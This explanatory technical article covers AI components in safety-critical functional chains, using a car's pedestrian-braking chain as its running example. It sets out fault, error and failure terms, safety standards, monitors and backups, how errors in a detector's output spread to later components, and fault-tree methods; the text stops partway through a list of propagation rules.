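# AI components in the functional chains of safety-critical systems, and how to test for and locate faults

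## What a functional chain is, and what fault, error and failure mean in it

A functional chain is the ordered set of functions, from sensing to actuation, that together deliver one function of a technical system. In a car's automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera records the road, software detects a pedestrian in the image, more software predicts whether the car will hit them, and a controller applies the brakes. Engineers call such a function safety-critical because its failure can injure or kill people.

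For decades engineers wrote the software in these chains by hand, as rules and equations that a reviewer could check against a specification. Some chains now contain an AI component, a part whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, surveys work on such components in automated driving, railway interlocking, aircraft collision avoidance and drones. As of 2023, the survey found no generally accepted way of developing them for safety-critical use.

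When a chain of this kind fails, someone has to find out which part was responsible. To do that, they need separate terms for the accident, the wrong message that led to it, and the cause of that message.

### The chain as systems engineers draw it

"Functional chain" has a precise meaning in Arcadia, a method from the French company Thales for designing complex systems with models. An Arcadia model records the functions of a system and the data they exchange. Voirin's *Functional chains* (2020) quotes his book on the method, which defines a functional chain as an ordered set of references to functions and to the exchanges that link them. The chain describes one possible path through the whole data flow in a particular context of use. If it has to carry data from end to end, for example so that engineers can calculate a delay, it may need extra conventions, such as one first function and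 one last function. CNES, the French space agency, defines the term more loosely in *Functional Chain Approach for Avionics Modelling and Simulation* (2021), as the set and succession of functional blocks that take part in one functionality or process of the system.

German automotive engineers speak of a *Wirkkette*, literally a chain of effects. The nearest English terms, "cause-effect chain" and "task sequence", come from research on the timing of vehicle software. *Estimating Latencies of Task Sequences in Multi-Core Automotive ECUs* (2018) defines a task sequence as a finite, ordered sequence of tasks that pass a signal along to implement a system function. Its worst-case latency is the longest possible time from the activation of the first task to the response of the last. *Estimating End-to-End Latencies in Automotive Cyber-physical Systems* (2020) also allows a sequence to start or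 end at a task that communicates over the vehicle's network, instead of running all the way from sensor to actuator, so one *Wirkkette* may consist of several software chains on different control units. The chains in the real automotive application used in *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) contain between 2 and 18 "runnables", the small units of application code that engineers group into tasks.

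Functional chains that are drawn separately can share functions in the vehicle. *Why feature dependencies challenge the requirements engineering of automotive systems* (2017) examined the driving-dynamics and driver-assistance software of a future vehicle, with 94 features and 325 elementary functions. Each feature was a network of functions, and one function could serve several features. A weak object detector may therefore impair both emergency braking and cruise control, and seeing both impaired can sometimes help engineers find the cause.

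### A car that must brake for a pedestrian

A car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian who has stepped onto the road. Its braking chain has six parts, two of which are AI components.

| Component | Receives | Passes on | AI component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | light from the road | 10 images (frames) a second | no |
| Detector | one image | a list of objects and their places in the image | yes |
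| Tracker | the lists from successive images | confirmed objects with position and speed | no |
| Trajectory predictor | confirmed objects and their recent movement | the path each object will probably take | yes |
| Planner | predicted paths and the car's own motion | a target speed and path | no |
| Brake controller | the target speed | brake pressure | no |

The car travels 1.39 metres between consecutive images. The tracker confirms an object only after three consecutive detections, so that the car does not brake hard for a reflection that appears in a single image. The third image comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and by then the car is 2.8 metres closer to the pedestrian.

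### Fault, error, failure

Engineers who work on dependable systems usually describe a breakdown in three steps, following a 2004 paper by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the defect in code, data, training, hardware or specification that causes the breakdown. An error is a wrong state inside a component, or a wrong output that one component passes to another. A failure occurs when the whole system departs from its required behaviour. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a Siemens case study by Zeller, extends the sequence to the hazard and the accident that may follow.

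Suppose a programmer has put a wrong sign into the tracker's speed calculation. This is the fault, and it has no effect as long as the objects in view stand still. Then a pedestrian walks into the car's path, and the tracker outputs that she is walking away from it. This is a primary error, because it arose in the tracker and was not caused by its input. The predictor works correctly, but from the wrong speed it predicts that she will be on the pavement two seconds later, which is a propagated error. The planner therefore does not brake, and the car hits her. The collision is the failure. A planner that slows down for any object within 15 metres, whatever its predicted path, might have stopped the car in time. Engineers call it masking when a later component suppresses an error so that no failure follows.

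The established safety standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety functions in industry generally and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, cover two kinds of fault. A random hardware fault occurs when a sound part goes wrong at an unpredictable moment, as when a bit flips in memory. Engineers can estimate how often this happens and add a spare part. A systematic fault is a mistake that a person or a tool made during development, such as a wrong sign in a formula. It produces the same error every time the same conditions return, so a second copy of the software doesn't protect against it. The standards therefore set out strict methods for design, review and testing.

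### A wrong output with nothing broken

Now suppose the tracker is correct, but the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk in image after image. The tracker never gets the three detections it needs, so the car does not brake, which is a failure. The empty object list is clearly an error, since the pedestrian was there. The fault is harder to identify. The program that runs the network does exactly what its programmers intended, the memory is intact, and the millions of numerical weights are the ones that training produced. No single weight is "wrong" in the way a sign can be.

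Misses of this kind are normal for learned perception. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes them partly to the image, which may be ambiguous at a distance or in poor light, and partly to learning. Training data may have gaps or labels that human annotators got wrong. Learning methods favour common cases over rare ones. They also pick up accidental regularities. One system meant to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

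A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality. Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, a limit of the specification or of the performance that can cause harm although nothing is broken. An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with a triggering condition, a circumstance in the world that brings it out. In the example, the insufficiency is the detector's weakness with dark clothing in low light, and the triggering condition is the dark coat in that evening's low light.

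Both sorts of cause can occur in the same chain, and safety analysis has started to treat them together. Zeller did so for a small rover with automatic braking, which measured distance by ultrasound and recognised pedestrians with a neural network. He extended the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of causes, to include "deficiencies", each of which combines an insufficiency with its triggering condition. He worked back from the actuator to the sensor and found where safeguards were missing. He gave no probabilities because he knew of no method to quantify a deficiency. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself under set conditions but may ask the driver to take over. This framework also covers hardware and software faults, performance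 limitations and insufficient specifications in one process.

The border between fault and insufficiency is not sharp. When a detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, the driver cannot tell which of the two is the cause. If the training set contained no images of such pedestrians, it seems fair to say the data has a fault, which the developers can correct by collecting more images. If it contained thousands and the detector still misses one such pedestrian in fifty, "limit of performance" is the better description, and the remedy may have to come from another part of the chain, such as a radar.

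### Requirements in percentages

The difficulty begins with how engineers specify a component. For the brake controller, they can write down the correct pressure for every target speed, with a tolerance and a deadline, and check whether any single output complies. Nobody can write a comparable rule over pixel values that is true if and only if an image contains a pedestrian. Developers instead use labelled images to show what they want, which Zeller calls "specification by example". The National Academies conclude that this specification always remains incomplete because developers can never collect every possible input. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that for an input between known examples the component will give an answer between the known answers. Mathematical proof covers only narrow properties and does not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on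 tests and estimated error rates.

A requirement for the detector is therefore usually statistical, such as finding 99 of 100 pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight. One miss does not breach this requirement, so a miss can lead to the collision even though the detector meets it. An investigator who checks each component against its own requirement will then find nothing wrong.

Percentages like these also cannot be compared directly with the targets of safety engineering, because they count wrong outputs, while the targets count dangerous failures. For the most critical systems, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out, the standards aim at about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or one in some 114,000 years, while 99% accuracy counts as excellent for a general AI application. At 10 images a second, an error in 1% of images comes to 360 wrong outputs an hour. Most wrong outputs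 concern objects that do not matter, or last for one image and disappear in the tracker. How many become dangerous depends on the rest of the chain, so it cannot be worked out from the detector's accuracy alone.

### Judging a run, and judging its parts

To find the origin of a failure, an investigator needs a rule or reference for telling right outputs from wrong ones, which testers call an oracle. The whole run is simple to judge by whether the car hit the pedestrian, but the outputs of individual components are much harder to judge. A 20-second test yields a single verdict but 200 detector outputs, and judging each output requires the pedestrian's true position in that image. A simulator can supply these positions, but a road recording cannot unless people label it. Even knowing what the pedestrian did is not quite enough to judge the predictor, because a forecast can turn out wrong without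 being bad. For example, a pedestrian who stopped at the kerb might just as well have walked on.

The car operates in a closed loop, meaning that its actions change what its sensors see next. If it had braked at image 30, image 31 would have shown the pedestrian farther away. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a key obstacle to finding root causes, since each module runs hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario and its outputs keep influencing later inputs. An engineer can run an improved detector on the recorded images and see that it now finds the pedestrian, but the images after the point where the car would have braked no longer match what its sensors would have seen. A simulator can run the scenario again with the loop closed, but the timing of the software and of the simulator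 may vary, and the same scenario does not always end the same way.

Different causes can also lead to the same outcome. Shaw and colleagues note that if a car drives into the vehicle ahead, perception may have missed that vehicle, or a badly configured control module may never have sent the brake command.

### Three levels of localisation

Fault localisation means finding the component, message, code or data that caused an observed failure. Shaw and colleagues give it a formal definition for automated driving. Let the system consist of elements *C* = {*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ}, which may be modules, files or lines of code, and let *f* be the failure. The task is to find a minimal subset *C′* ⊆ *C* such that *f* still occurs only if the elements of *C′* remain in place. They distinguish three levels, which in the braking example would give these answers:

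- At module level, the detector (or, in the story of the wrong sign, the tracker).
- At message level, the empty object lists that the detector sent for images 31 to 36.
- At code level, the line with the wrong sign. Parameters count here too, and so do the rules that decide which driving function has priority.

The definition suits a program that can be cut down piece by piece until only the faulty part is left. A car without its detector does not drive at all, so in practice an investigator will more often change a component's output than remove the component. Looking for faults at the code level also works badly for AI components, because no faulty line corresponds to the missed pedestrian. Once the search reaches a neural network, Shaw and colleagues write, the problem largely becomes one of general neural-network debugging. Locating faults in ordinary code is not easy either. Shaw and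 colleagues cite an earlier study of bugs in automated driving software by Garcia and colleagues, in which a repair changed 104 lines on average.

To map this research for their own study, they searched the literature database OpenAlex for work from January 2015 to February 2025 that combined a term for automated driving with a term such as "debug", "diagnosis" or "repair". The search returned 6,641 papers. Two reviewers independently screened the 2,000 that the database ranked as most relevant, and two more checked the rejections. They then followed up the references of the papers they had kept, added "root cause" to the search terms and repeated the process. Fifteen papers remained, of which 13 offer a debugging method and two only analyse past bugs and their corrections.

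The number of methods is small partly because of how the study selected papers. It included only papers about what happens after a failure has been discovered, and it excluded general work on explaining neural networks. It also includes nothing since February 2025. The text matches some papers to the three levels under labels that disagree with the study's own list, so a count of papers at each level would be unreliable. Still, 13 methods is very few compared with the literature on testing, which already fills several surveys.

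The most important exclusion Shaw and colleagues made is end-to-end systems, which consist entirely of learned models. They left these out on the grounds that most debugging techniques need access to intermediate modules, which end-to-end systems don't provide. Their three levels and the 15 papers therefore apply to cars whose functional chain an engineer can separate into modules.

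## Where an AI component sits in the chain and what is placed around it

The braking chain has AI in two places, the detector and the trajectory predictor. Engineers also use learned components to control actuators directly, to check other components, or to advise a human operator. An AI component's position affects safety because it determines which later stages could still correct its errors. It also determines which signals an engineer can record to find faults.

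| Position | What enters | What leaves | What can still correct an error | What an engineer can record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice outside the safety function | sensor readings | a forecast or warning on a screen | the operator, and any automatic safety function | readings, forecasts, the operator's actions |
| Perception | images, radar or lidar (laser distance) data | a list of objects | the tracker, other sensors, a cautious planner | sensor data, object lists, confidence values |
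| Prediction or decision | objects and their movements | expected paths, or a target speed | limits in the planner or controller | objects, paths, target speeds |
| Direct control | sensor data or a target speed | steering and braking commands | a separate monitor or the driver | sensor data and commands |
| Monitoring | another component's input or output | an alarm, or a switch to a backup | often nothing, if the alarm does not come | the monitored signals and the alarms |

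Real vehicles have more learned components than the braking example. In the typical architecture that the National Academies describe, perception alone has eight vision components. Their outputs go to modules that combine the sensor data and estimate the car's position, and these may be learned too. A wrong object position can therefore come from any of several learned components.

A later component can account for an AI component's uncertainty only if the AI component reports it. Suppose the detector cannot identify something 100 metres ahead. If it leaves the object out of its list, the planner cannot react to it. If it reports an unknown object, the car can slow down, and the next images may show what the object is. The National Academies therefore want learned components to report calibrated uncertainty, which means, for example, that 99% of the answers given a probability of 0.99 are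 right.

### Usage levels

A technical report by the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. Engineers usually call it TR 5469, and India has adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It offers six usage levels as an example of a classification:

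- **A1:** The AI is part of a safety-relevant system and can make the system's decisions automatically. The detector in the braking chain belongs here.
- **A2:** The AI is part of such a system but cannot make its decisions, for example because it only diagnoses faults.
- **B1 and B2:** Engineers use the AI only during development. B1 applies if the function they develop with it can decide automatically, B2 if it cannot.
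- **C:** The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** The AI is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, because the designers have separated the two well enough.

TR 5469 combines these levels with three classes of technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known method yet reduces the risk sufficiently. Deep neural networks usually fall into Class II or III.

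At level D, developers can apply the existing standards whatever the class. At every other level, Class III has no known acceptable route, and the AI may learn only during development. Developers therefore benefit greatly from showing that their system belongs at level D.

### An AI system beside an emergency shutdown

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes level D for a system that advises operators while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen becomes flammable in air at a concentration of 4%. If sensors in the ship's tank connection space measure that concentration, a conventional logic unit closes the valves and stops the pumps. This emergency shutdown uses no AI. Shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, so operators want to learn of a leak early enough to avoid one.

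The AI system first uses seven small neural networks to estimate the leak rate from 29 sensors during the first ten seconds of a leak. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts how the hydrogen will spread and gives a confidence band for each value. If the forecast concentration approaches 4%, the display shows recommended measures, such as slower refuelling or active ventilation, and the operator decides whether to take them.

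The claim of independence is strongest for the automatic shutdown, since nothing the AI outputs can prevent it. But the AI receives copies of the sensor readings that the shutdown uses, so if a sensor reads too low, both systems go wrong. Operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand from the control room where they see the forecast, and a reassuring forecast may lead them to wait.

Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the system would underestimate the hazard when a leak is most severe. The networks severely underestimated leaks of more than 1 gram per second, for which there was little training data. The second stage treats their estimate as exact, so its confidence band does not allow for errors in it. Flehmig and colleagues rely on warning flags and the automatic shutdown to contain the problem, but the component that checks incoming data and the one that monitors the AI still need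 concrete implementation.

The system's purpose is another reason not to assign it to level D. It is supposed to make emergency shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469's example for level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often that system has to act. Suppose the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands. If operators who trust the forecast let 20 leaks a year, instead of 10, reach 4%, the expected number of failed shutdowns doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 a year, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before.

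Nobody knows whether operators would behave like this, because Flehmig and colleagues tested their models on experimental and simulated gas releases without operators. An older rule of thumb would support Flehmig and colleagues. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) write that assistance systems normally need no safety integrity level (the grade from 1 to 4 that sets how reliable a safety function must be) if a human can always override them. The hydrogen operators can always override the AI, but they need a reason to do so, and much of what they know about how the leak will develop comes from the AI. Level C therefore seems the better fit. It would impose additional requirements on the developers and rule out learning in operation.

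### From the system's target to the AI component's

TR 5469 gives guidance, while the requirements are to come in a technical specification, TS 22440, which is still unfinished. Its working draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is listed with a date in May 2024, and in 2026 Flehmig and colleagues described it as a committee draft. The specification covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system with AI, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC also have a proposal for a separate part with guidance.

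In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles. Simkin (2021) groups it with ISO 21448, which has an annex on machine learning, and ISO/TS 5083, which has one on AI in automated driving. In aviation, 2024 guidance from the European regulator EASA also covers machine learning that only assists a human, for example by giving advice.

In the approach of TR 5469, developers first assess the safety of the whole system, then derive how reliable the function with the AI component must be, and finally set a failure-rate target for the component. Braband and Schäbe propose a way to set this target. A safety function is allowed a certain rate of dangerous random failures, which engineers normally allocate to hardware, and they would allocate part of it to the AI. This differs from the usual treatment of software, whose errors are considered systematic and are not given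 a rate.

To check whether a component stays within its share, developers need to know how often it will be wrong in use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define this for a classifier as

*G* = Σₓ **1**[*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] · *O*(*x*)

Here *N*(*x*) is the network's answer to the input *x*, *f*(*x*) is the right answer, and *O*(*x*) is the probability of meeting *x* in operation. The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a given *O*, the sum corresponds to the "probability of failure on demand" that IEC 61508 uses. However, it treats all wrong answers alike, including those that a tracker or planner would mask. Bensalem and colleagues list how to translate system-level measures into component-level ones as an open research question.

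Operating experience can serve as a substitute, but it takes a long time to collect. Braband and Schäbe put the necessary record at 3 million hours without failure for the lowest integrity level and 300 million for the highest, which would take a single device about 34,000 years. A large fleet would collect the hours faster, but retraining changes the component's behaviour, so the old record may no longer apply.

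### Guards, monitors and backups

Since developers can rarely demonstrate such failure rates for the AI component itself, they put other components around it. TR 5469 describes monitors on the input and output of the AI, together with a conventional backup. Flehmig and colleagues adopt an extension of this pattern with a separate input guard. In the braking chain, the full arrangement would work like this:

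1. The input guard checks that the image is complete, recent and in the right format. A further check can compare it with the training data and raise an alarm if it is too different.
2. The detector produces its object list.
3. The output monitor compares the list with other information, for example from a radar.
4. If the two disagree, a switch hands over to the backup, which brakes.

The monitor must compare the detector's output with other information. When the detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs an empty list, which is also the correct output for an empty road. A monitor that only checks whether the list is well formed and within plausible limits would accept it.

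Input checks have a similar weakness. A network may fail on an image that is ordinary by every simple measure. A learned check for unfamiliar inputs can also fail because, according to the National Academies, a network learns to represent only the aspects of an image it needed during training. If it never needed height to tell its classes apart, it may represent an unusually tall object just like a familiar one, and the check will then miss it. The network's confidence is also an unreliable warning, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

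#### Switching in time

Engineers know one form of the backup arrangement as Simplex. A complex controller runs the system as long as it is safe to let it, and a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over when it is not. The hard part is the rule for switching. Suppose a network sets the car's speed, the simple controller can only brake fully, and a stationary obstacle lies ahead. Every 0.1 seconds, the switch does the following:

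1. It reads the car's speed *v* and the distance to the obstacle from sensors that the network does not use.
2. It calculates the distance needed to stop. At 13.9 metres per second, with a deceleration *a* of 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance *v*²/2*a* is about 12 metres. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act adds almost 3 metres, which makes 15.
3. It adds the 1.4 metres that the car will travel before the next check.
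4. If the obstacle is nearer than the total of about 16 metres, it hands over to the simple controller.

A switch that triggered only when the obstacle was 12 metres away would detect the danger correctly but too late to prevent the collision. TR 5469 therefore calls for a safe state to still be reachable when the switch detects the danger. The arrangement also assumes that a safe state exists. A car can usually reach one by stopping, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep flying it.

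A milder alternative is the safety cage, which leaves the AI in control but limits its outputs to a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the limiter in effect determines the behaviour and the AI brings no benefit. If the range depends only on the current input, it may be unsafe for anything with momentum, such as a car, which keeps moving for some time after the command to stop.

Both arrangements make later investigation harder because the network's error causes no collision when the backup brakes in time. Engineers therefore have to record every intervention and treat it as a reason to look for a fault.

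### Why redundant networks fail together

The usual protection for hardware is a second copy. For AI components, TR 5469 describes using several networks, which either vote or have their outputs combined by another component, in the hope that they rarely make the same mistake. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, only 0.01% of pedestrians are missed by both.

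But detectors miss some kinds of pedestrians more often than others. Suppose 2% of pedestrians wear dark coats at dusk, and both detectors learned from data that contained few of them. Each detector misses 40% of these pedestrians and 0.2% of all others, which is still about 1% overall. Even if the detectors' misses are independent within the dark-coat group, both detectors will miss 16% of that group. Across all pedestrians, both will miss about 0.32%, which is 32 times the rate for detectors whose misses are fully independent.

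The general relation is short. Let *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₂(*x*) be the probabilities that the two detectors fail in situation *x*. Then

*P*(both fail) = *p̄*₁ · *p̄*₂ + Cov(*p*₁, *p*₂)

where *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average failure rates and the covariance measures how far the two find the same situations difficult. Similar training data makes the covariance positive. The hydrogen system provides a real case. Its seven networks had the same training data and differed in their random starting values, and their average was still far too low for the largest leaks. Flehmig and colleagues use the spread between the networks as a warning sign, but networks that are wrong in the same direction can agree closely.

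To reduce such common failures, TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors and types of AI. For the dark coat, a different sensor is probably the most promising option, since radar does not depend on visible light. Separate teams may help much less if both collect their images mainly in daytime. According to TR 5469, developers who rely on redundancy should also show by simulation that common failures do not occur. But the simulation has to include the situations in which they would occur, which are often ones the developers did not think of when they collected the training data.

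### A monitor beside a network that keeps learning

Another question is whether engineers can test a monitor once and then keep it while they improve the AI. Let *r* be the number of crashes per kilometre that the AI would cause on its own, and *c* the monitor's coverage, the share of those crashes that it prevents. The vehicle then crashes *r*(1 − *c*) times per kilometre. If *c* stayed the same as the AI improved, any reduction in *r* would reduce the vehicle's crash rate by the same proportion.

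Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. A single neural network drove the car, and they saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning. It measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with lidar, which the network did not use, and braked when a crash seemed imminent.

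Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, covering 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. Terrosi and colleagues first let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same run with the monitor and enabled emergency braking only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without this rule, an early false alarm might have slowed the car and changed the rest of the run, so that the hazard never arose.

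Training made the network safer on its own, although not at every step. The monitor prevented 76% of crashes for C2 with normal traffic but only 57% for C5. The effect on the whole vehicle was clearest with twice the normal number of vehicles on the road:

| With twice as many vehicles | C2 | C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
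| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2, but when both had the monitor, C5 crashed 18% more often. To keep the vehicle as safe as it was with C2 and the monitor, the monitor would have had to prevent at least 66% of C5's crashes. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the monitor was less effective with C5 because the network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were hard for the monitor to prevent.

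With the monitor, C5 did worse than C2 at all four traffic levels, though the difference in normal traffic was only about 4%. C5's crash rate with the monitor averaged 0.174 per kilometre across the four levels. An engineer who estimated this rate from C5's crash rate without the monitor and the monitor's coverage for C2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The experiment shows that the effect can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. It followed only one training sequence, and the network was still crashing every two or three kilometres when training ended, so a mature system might behave differently. The monitor also could not cause accidents in the experiment, though in real traffic it might do so by braking hard in front of another car. Even so, the result means that a safety argument cannot simply assume that the monitor's coverage stays constant. Terrosi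 and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the AI and its monitor together after every change to the AI, which takes far more work than testing them separately.

### Chains that are learned as a whole

The network in this experiment covered the entire chain, from perception to motion control, so its monitor could react only to dangerous actions, as Terrosi and colleagues point out. In a modular chain, engineers can place a monitor after each component. They can check the object list before the car moves and compare it with the pedestrian's true position. A fully end-to-end network has no object list. Engineers can record what the sensors measured, what the car did, and a very large number of internal values whose meaning nobody specified.

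UniAD, a driving network from 2023, lies between these designs. It has separate modules for tracking, mapping, predicting movement and planning, but its developers trained them together to improve the final plan. The modules mainly exchange learned vectors, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. The network can also output objects and predicted paths that a person can read, so engineers can inspect more than they could in a single undivided network.

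The signals between the modules differ from those readable outputs. Even if the tracking module outputs the pedestrian in the right place, the vector that goes to the planner may lack something the planner needs. Engineers also cannot write a range check for this vector as easily as they could for a distance in metres. Bensalem and colleagues raise a related problem with testing methods taken from ordinary software, which is that neurons do not have clear meanings as program variables do. TR 5469 also warns that understanding the middle layers of a network is not enough to justify its behaviour as safe, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

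## How an error passes from one component to the next

When the components of a chain exchange signals that people can read, an engineer can trace an error from one signal to the next. A component that receives an error may mask it, pass it on unchanged, amplify it, or turn it into another kind of error. The outcome depends on the component, the kind of error, and very often how long the error lasts.

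### Seven errors in an object list

The detector in the braking chain can hand on at least seven kinds of error.

| Error in the object list | What may mask it | What it can turn into |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | the tracker, if it already knows the pedestrian and the gap is short | late braking, or none |
| False object | the tracker, if the object appears in fewer than three consecutive images | braking for nothing, with a risk of being hit from behind |
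| Wrong class | the planner, if it brakes for anything in the car's path | a wrong predicted path |
| Wrong position | the tracker, if it averages over several images | a wrong speed, then a path that is metres out |
| Unstable output | the tracker, if it links the changing detections to one object | a missed object, or one without a usable history of movement |
| Misplaced confidence | another sensor, if it carries enough weight | a missed object, or a wrong position that overrides a right one |
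| Late output | the tracker, if it knows how old the data are | a position that was right some time ago |

The effect of a miss depends on when it happens. Most trackers keep a confirmed object for a few images after its last detection, so a single miss after confirmation does no harm. A miss before confirmation can delay braking. If the detector finds the pedestrian in images 1 and 2 but misses her in image 3, the count starts again and the tracker cannot confirm her before image 6. The delay is 0.3 seconds, in which the car travels 4.2 metres.

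Position errors grow because the tracker uses the detected positions to calculate speed. Suppose the detector places the pedestrian correctly in one image and 0.3 metres too far to the left in the next, 0.1 seconds later. If the tracker uses only these two images, its speed error is 3 metres per second, about twice walking pace. Two seconds ahead, the predicted path is wrong by 6 metres. Comparing positions a full second apart reduces the speed error to 0.3 metres per second and the path error to 0.6 metres, but the tracker then takes longer to detect that a pedestrian has started to walk.

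A wrong class may have no effect until it reaches the predictor. If the detector classifies the pedestrian as a lamp post, the tracker still reports her position correctly, but the predictor may predict that she will stay on the pavement. An unstable class can do more damage than a consistently wrong one. Suppose the label alternates between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the tracker only links detections of the same class. The tracker then has two candidates and confirms neither, because neither appears in three consecutive images. The planner receives an empty list, even though the detector found a person in the right place in every image.

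Confidence matters most where a component combines several sources. For example, the car may also have a radar that correctly measures 24 metres to the pedestrian, while the camera's estimate is 30 metres. A common method weights each measurement by the inverse square of its stated uncertainty. If this uncertainty is 1 metre for the radar and a realistic 3 metres for the camera, the combined distance is 24.6 metres. If the camera's stated uncertainty is only 0.5 metres, the result is 28.8 metres, and the car loses more than 4 metres of braking distance even though the radar was right.

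### Error permeability

To compare such paths, engineers need a number for how easily errors get through each component. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001), in *An approach for analysing the propagation of data errors in software*, proposed one for the software of embedded control systems. They call it error permeability and define it for each pair of an input *i* and an output *k* of a component as

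*P*ᵢₖ = Pr(error in output *k* | error in input *i*)

The probability that an error passes along a path through several components is calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step. Suppose an error in the object list leads to a wrong tracker output with probability 0.2, a wrong tracker output leads to a wrong predicted path with probability 0.5, and a wrong predicted path leads to a wrong target speed with probability 0.9. An error in the object list then reaches the target speed along this path with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. This probability does not depend on how often the detector errs. If the detector has an error rate of 1%, it produces 360 wrong object lists an hour, which would lead to about 32 wrong target speeds an hour, most of them presumably brief or small.

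Hiller and colleagues use these products in both directions. An engineer can draw a tree of all the paths an error might take from a system input and find the most likely one. The engineer can also draw the tree backwards from a wrong system output to see which inputs most probably led to it. The backward tree gives a sensible order for checking components after a failure, but it cannot show which of them failed.

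The multiplication is valid only if each component's permeability is the same for errors that arrive along the path as for the errors that engineers used to measure it. This is doubtful in the braking chain, because the tracker removes short errors and lets long ones through, and long errors are harder for the predictor to mask. If the predictor's permeability is 0.5 for errors in single images but 0.9 for lasting ones, the path's true figure is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.16, almost twice the first result.

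Hiller and colleagues point out that permeability depends on the component's workload and on the type of error. One earlier study had reported that from a given place in a program, either nearly all data errors reach the output or nearly none do. If this pattern were general, engineers could characterise each place by injecting a few errors, but Hiller and colleagues did not find it in their results. They also warn that an error with a permeability of zero can still be harmful, because it may have left a wrong value in the component's memory. Trackers have such a memory, as does any predictor that uses past movement.

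A single figure for a whole component is weaker still. The obvious choice is the average propagation probability over all pairs of inputs and outputs. *EPIC* (2004), a longer version of the work by Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, explains that this average is a real probability only if the inputs are independent and an error on one input affects one output at a time, which it says is seldom true in practice. It uses the average to rank components, so that developers know where to put error checks first. The errors most likely to propagate do not always do the most damage, so *EPIC* adds separate measures of impact and criticality.

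The condition "error in the input" is hard to apply to an AI component, because an image can be slightly noisy, dim or blurred, and no threshold separates a wrong image from a right one. The detector also misses people in good images. Permeability excludes these primary errors by definition, although they may be the larger part of the problem for a learned component.

### Component fault trees and propagation rules

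Engineers without measured probabilities can still use a component fault tree to record, in Boolean logic, which errors lead to which. For each component, they list the failure modes that can appear at its inputs and outputs, add basic events for internal faults, and connect these with AND, OR and NOT gates. Joining the outputs of one component to the inputs of the next gives a fault tree for the system. When a supplier replaces a sensor, engineers replace only that sensor's part of the tree.

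In *ALFRED*, Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann (2021) applied the method to a radio-controlled car that brakes when one of its two ultrasonic sensors reports an obstacle. In each sensor's tree, the basic event "false negative" leads to the output failure "obstacle not detected". Even this simple function needed 22 output failure modes. It also depended on a battery and a microcontroller, which exchange no data with the other components and so have no ports through which their failures could enter the tree. The paper therefore uses an OR gate to add the failures of such a part to every failure mode of the components that rely on it. This overestimates the danger but saves engineers from working out each effect separately. In the braking chain, the failures of the processor that runs the detector could be added to the detector's failure modes in the same way.

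The radio-controlled car contained no learned component, and the method would fit a learned detector poorly. The tree treats "obstacle not detected" as either true or false. That suits a sensor with a broken wire, but a detector with a 1% miss rate makes the event true every ten seconds on average, usually without consequence. The tree cannot distinguish one miss from thirty in a row. If engineers multiply the probabilities for two redundant detectors at an AND gate, they also assume that the misses are independent, but both detectors may miss the same pedestrian in a dark coat.

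The fault propagation and transformation calculus, which Malcolm Wallace published in 2005, uses rules in place of gates. Each rule states which kind of error leaves a component when a certain kind enters. For the braking chain, some of the rules might be:

- **Detector:** no error → missed object
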